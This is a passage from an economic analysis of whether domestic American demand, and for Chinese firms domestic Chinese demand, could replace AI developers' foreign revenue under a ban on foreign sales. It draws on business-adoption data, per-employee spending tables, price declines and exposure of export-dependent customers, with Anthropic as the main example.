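| Ramp customers' token spending with Anthropic | October | 1.5% | Almost 7 years |

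The last two rows are projections from a single weak month, which is limited evidence. But they are the only rows that cover American buyers alone. The others include foreign demand, which a ban would eliminate. Sacra's estimate and Ramp's data could both be right if Anthropic's recent growth came mostly from abroad, or from large American companies that do not pay through Ramp.

Anthropic also had more demand in the third quarter than its long-term capacity could meet, so it rented expensive short-term compute. Some of the capacity that foreign customers used could therefore have gone to Americans immediately. How much foreign revenue this would replace depends on how many Americans want more AI and what they would pay for it.

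### How much more Americans could buy

Most American businesses still don't use AI. The Census Bureau's survey found that 24.6% used it in early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied. The number of businesses using AI therefore grew about 10% a quarter. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share was 40.7% among companies with at least 250 employees and ranged from 21% to 34% across smaller size groups. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the survey then covered only AI used in producing goods or services.

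Ramp's figure is much higher, with 56.8% of its customers paying for AI in October. Its index covers only those customers, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes a similar result for September as covering "all businesses". The index also leaves out free tools, which the Census question includes, so the Census figure should be higher than Ramp's if Ramp's customers were typical. They therefore probably adopt AI much more readily than most companies.

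How much users spend matters more than how many there are. Among Ramp's customers, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian reports monthly spending per employee of $16.32 at the median firm, $801 in the top 10% and $10,200 in the top 1%. The next table shows how many more employees American companies would have to buy AI for at each spending level to replace Anthropic's foreign sales, estimated earlier at $22.6 billion a year.

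| Spending level | Per employee per year | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $196 | 115 million |
| Top 10% | $9,600 | 2.4 million |
| Top 1% | $122,000 | 185,000 |

The first row would cover roughly 70% of employees on American payrolls. Ordinary office subscriptions could not replace Anthropic's foreign sales, but a few hundred companies spending like the top 1% could. Companies that spend that much are mostly venture-backed start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. If investors lost interest in AI, many of these companies would cut their spending at the same time, and the developers could then also find it harder to raise money.

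Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were paying about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Growth will almost certainly slow long before another ninefold increase, which would take the company's revenue to $720 billion a year, about 40% more than all of Google's businesses earn now.

The spending is also concentrated in engineering teams, which accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, down from a peak in the summer. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. If Anthropic's domestic sales had the same mix and engineering sales stopped growing, its other domestic sales would have to grow to 2.8 times their current level to replace a lost third of its revenue. Kharazian expects support teams to choose cheaper, faster models, which would make that growth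 harder to achieve.

### Falling prices

The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in a month, and after such a fall customers have to use 27% more tokens to keep a developer's revenue unchanged. Anthropic estimates that discounts and lower prices for new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. The effect was modest, but Anthropic was not trying to fill a third of its capacity with new customers.

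A ban on foreign sales could leave a developer with idle chips. If foreigners had used a third of the capacity that serves customers, Americans would have to use 50% more to fill the gap. Suppose they would do this only if prices fell by 20%. If the developer had earned $90 billion before the ban, including $60 billion at home, its home revenue would rise by 20% to $72 billion. All its chips would be in use again, but it would have recovered only $12 billion of the $30 billion it lost. If several developers had spare capacity at once, prices would probably fall further.

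### What businesses expect to gain from AI

Companies will not keep paying more for AI than it is worth to them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They expected, on average, that AI would raise productivity at their companies by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their companies over the previous three years.

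A productivity gain of 1.4% in an economy of about $33 trillion is worth some $460 billion a year. This suggests a rough ceiling on what American businesses would spend on AI, not a forecast. They could replace the roughly $50 billion that the main developers earn abroad and remain well under that ceiling. There is much less room for the worldwide growth that developers have planned for, because businesses would want to keep most of the gain and Anthropic alone needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recover its commitments.

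The ceiling may be too low because the executives answered by early 2026, before the strongest current models existed, and their companies may have found more uses for AI since. The survey also excludes the value that households get from the AI they buy.

### Using the freed chips for research

A developer could run its own experiments on its spare chips instead of finding new customers for them, and Anthropic has a strong reason to do so. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI speed up AI research, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. On 2 November the company told investors it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Eight days later it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

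In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. If serving customers still cost 15% of revenue, as it did in the first half of the year, about $7.3 billion of that went to research, training and internal use. Moving the chips that served a third of its customers to those uses would have added about $0.85 billion, or 12%. A ban could therefore give Anthropic's researchers more computing power, at least for a while.

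When foreign customers leave, a developer can give the chips that served them to its researchers, but for every $100 of lost revenue, the researchers gain the use of only about $15 worth of chips. Their experiments earn nothing until they lead to a model that somebody buys, and the developer has to pay its suppliers in the meantime. If it keeps the chips, it also keeps paying rent on them, so it loses more funding than if it let the leases end.

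A government that cared only about research might see little harm, or even a small benefit, in a ban on foreign sales as long as Anthropic's reserves covered the shortfall.

### Businesses run by AI

Developers might also find new customers in companies where AI agents do most of the work. These companies could buy computing around the clock, and American developers could supply them without selling abroad.

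Autonomous AI agents are not yet an important source of demand. If agents worked continuously without employees to direct them, Sunday would account for one-seventh (14.3%) of their weekly use. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of businesses' token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of card transactions (6.5%).

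Even if employees used no AI on Sundays, agents running evenly through the week could account for at most 44% of use. If employees' use follows the same weekly pattern as card payments, the agents' share is close to zero. The data do not show that autonomous use shrank, since total use grew and Sunday's total may have grown with it. They also cannot identify agents that employees start on Monday and stop on Friday.

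A business run by AI would still need customers. If it sold software or designs abroad, its purchases of AI would depend on foreign customers too.

### American customers that sell abroad

The same is true of many ordinary American companies, including those that, like Microsoft, build Claude into software they sell abroad. If they lost foreign sales, they would buy less from Anthropic, and its American revenue would fall too.

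Let *d* be the fraction of a developer's home revenue that would disappear if its American customers lost their own foreign sales. The developer's total exposure is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*d*, where *s* is the foreign share of its revenue. With *s* at one-third, even a moderate *d* means domestic demand would take much longer to replace the lost revenue. The values of *d* here are assumptions.

| *d* | Share of revenue exposed | Quarters to regrow at 10% a quarter |
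|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4.3 |
| 20% | 47% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 60% | 9.6 |

The industries that buy the most AI make a high *d* more likely. According to FRED Blog, adoption is highest in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, followed by finance and insurance. It is lowest in construction and in hotels and restaurants, which mostly serve customers nearby. AI businesses on Stripe are another example. Payments to those in the United States rose by 104% in a year, compared with 67% in the European Union, but Tedeschi notes that these figures reflect demand from around the world.

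*d* is still probably well below the share of revenue these customers earn abroad. Microsoft earns about half its revenue in other countries, but its programmers would have nearly as much code to write if it sold only to Americans. Because engineering teams account for a large share of AI spending, the immediate damage would be limited, although a company that lost half its income would eventually employ fewer engineers.

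The scope of the government's action also matters. If it blocked only direct foreign access to a model, American software companies might gain foreign customers who could no longer use the model themselves. If other countries retaliated against American software in general, *d* would rise even for companies whose foreign customers never used Claude.

### Developers based in China

Chinese developers differ more than American ones in how easily domestic demand could replace their foreign revenue. MiniMax earned only 27% of its revenue in mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, so its sales there would have to grow to 3.7 times their size to replace the rest. If they grew 10% a quarter, that would take about three and a half years. Zhipu, which already sold mostly at home, would need far less time.

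Chinese developers may also find customers more easily than chips. A developer that has to turn away subscribers because it lacks computing power, as Moonshot did, could give the capacity its foreign customers had used to people already waiting, though it would earn less if Chinese customers paid less. It could also use the chips for research, where they would be worth more to it than to an American developer because it would struggle to buy more.

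Foreigners who run a Chinese developer's open-weight models without paying provide no revenue that domestic demand would have to replace. But free weights also limit what the developer can charge in China, because companies there can download the model and run it themselves.

Demand for AI within China depends on foreign markets too. For example, Chinese retailers and games companies that advertise abroad could also be among the buyers of Chinese AI. Beijing could stop foreigners from using a Chinese model without affecting these companies' exports, but if other countries responded with trade barriers, Chinese AI developers could lose sales at home as well.
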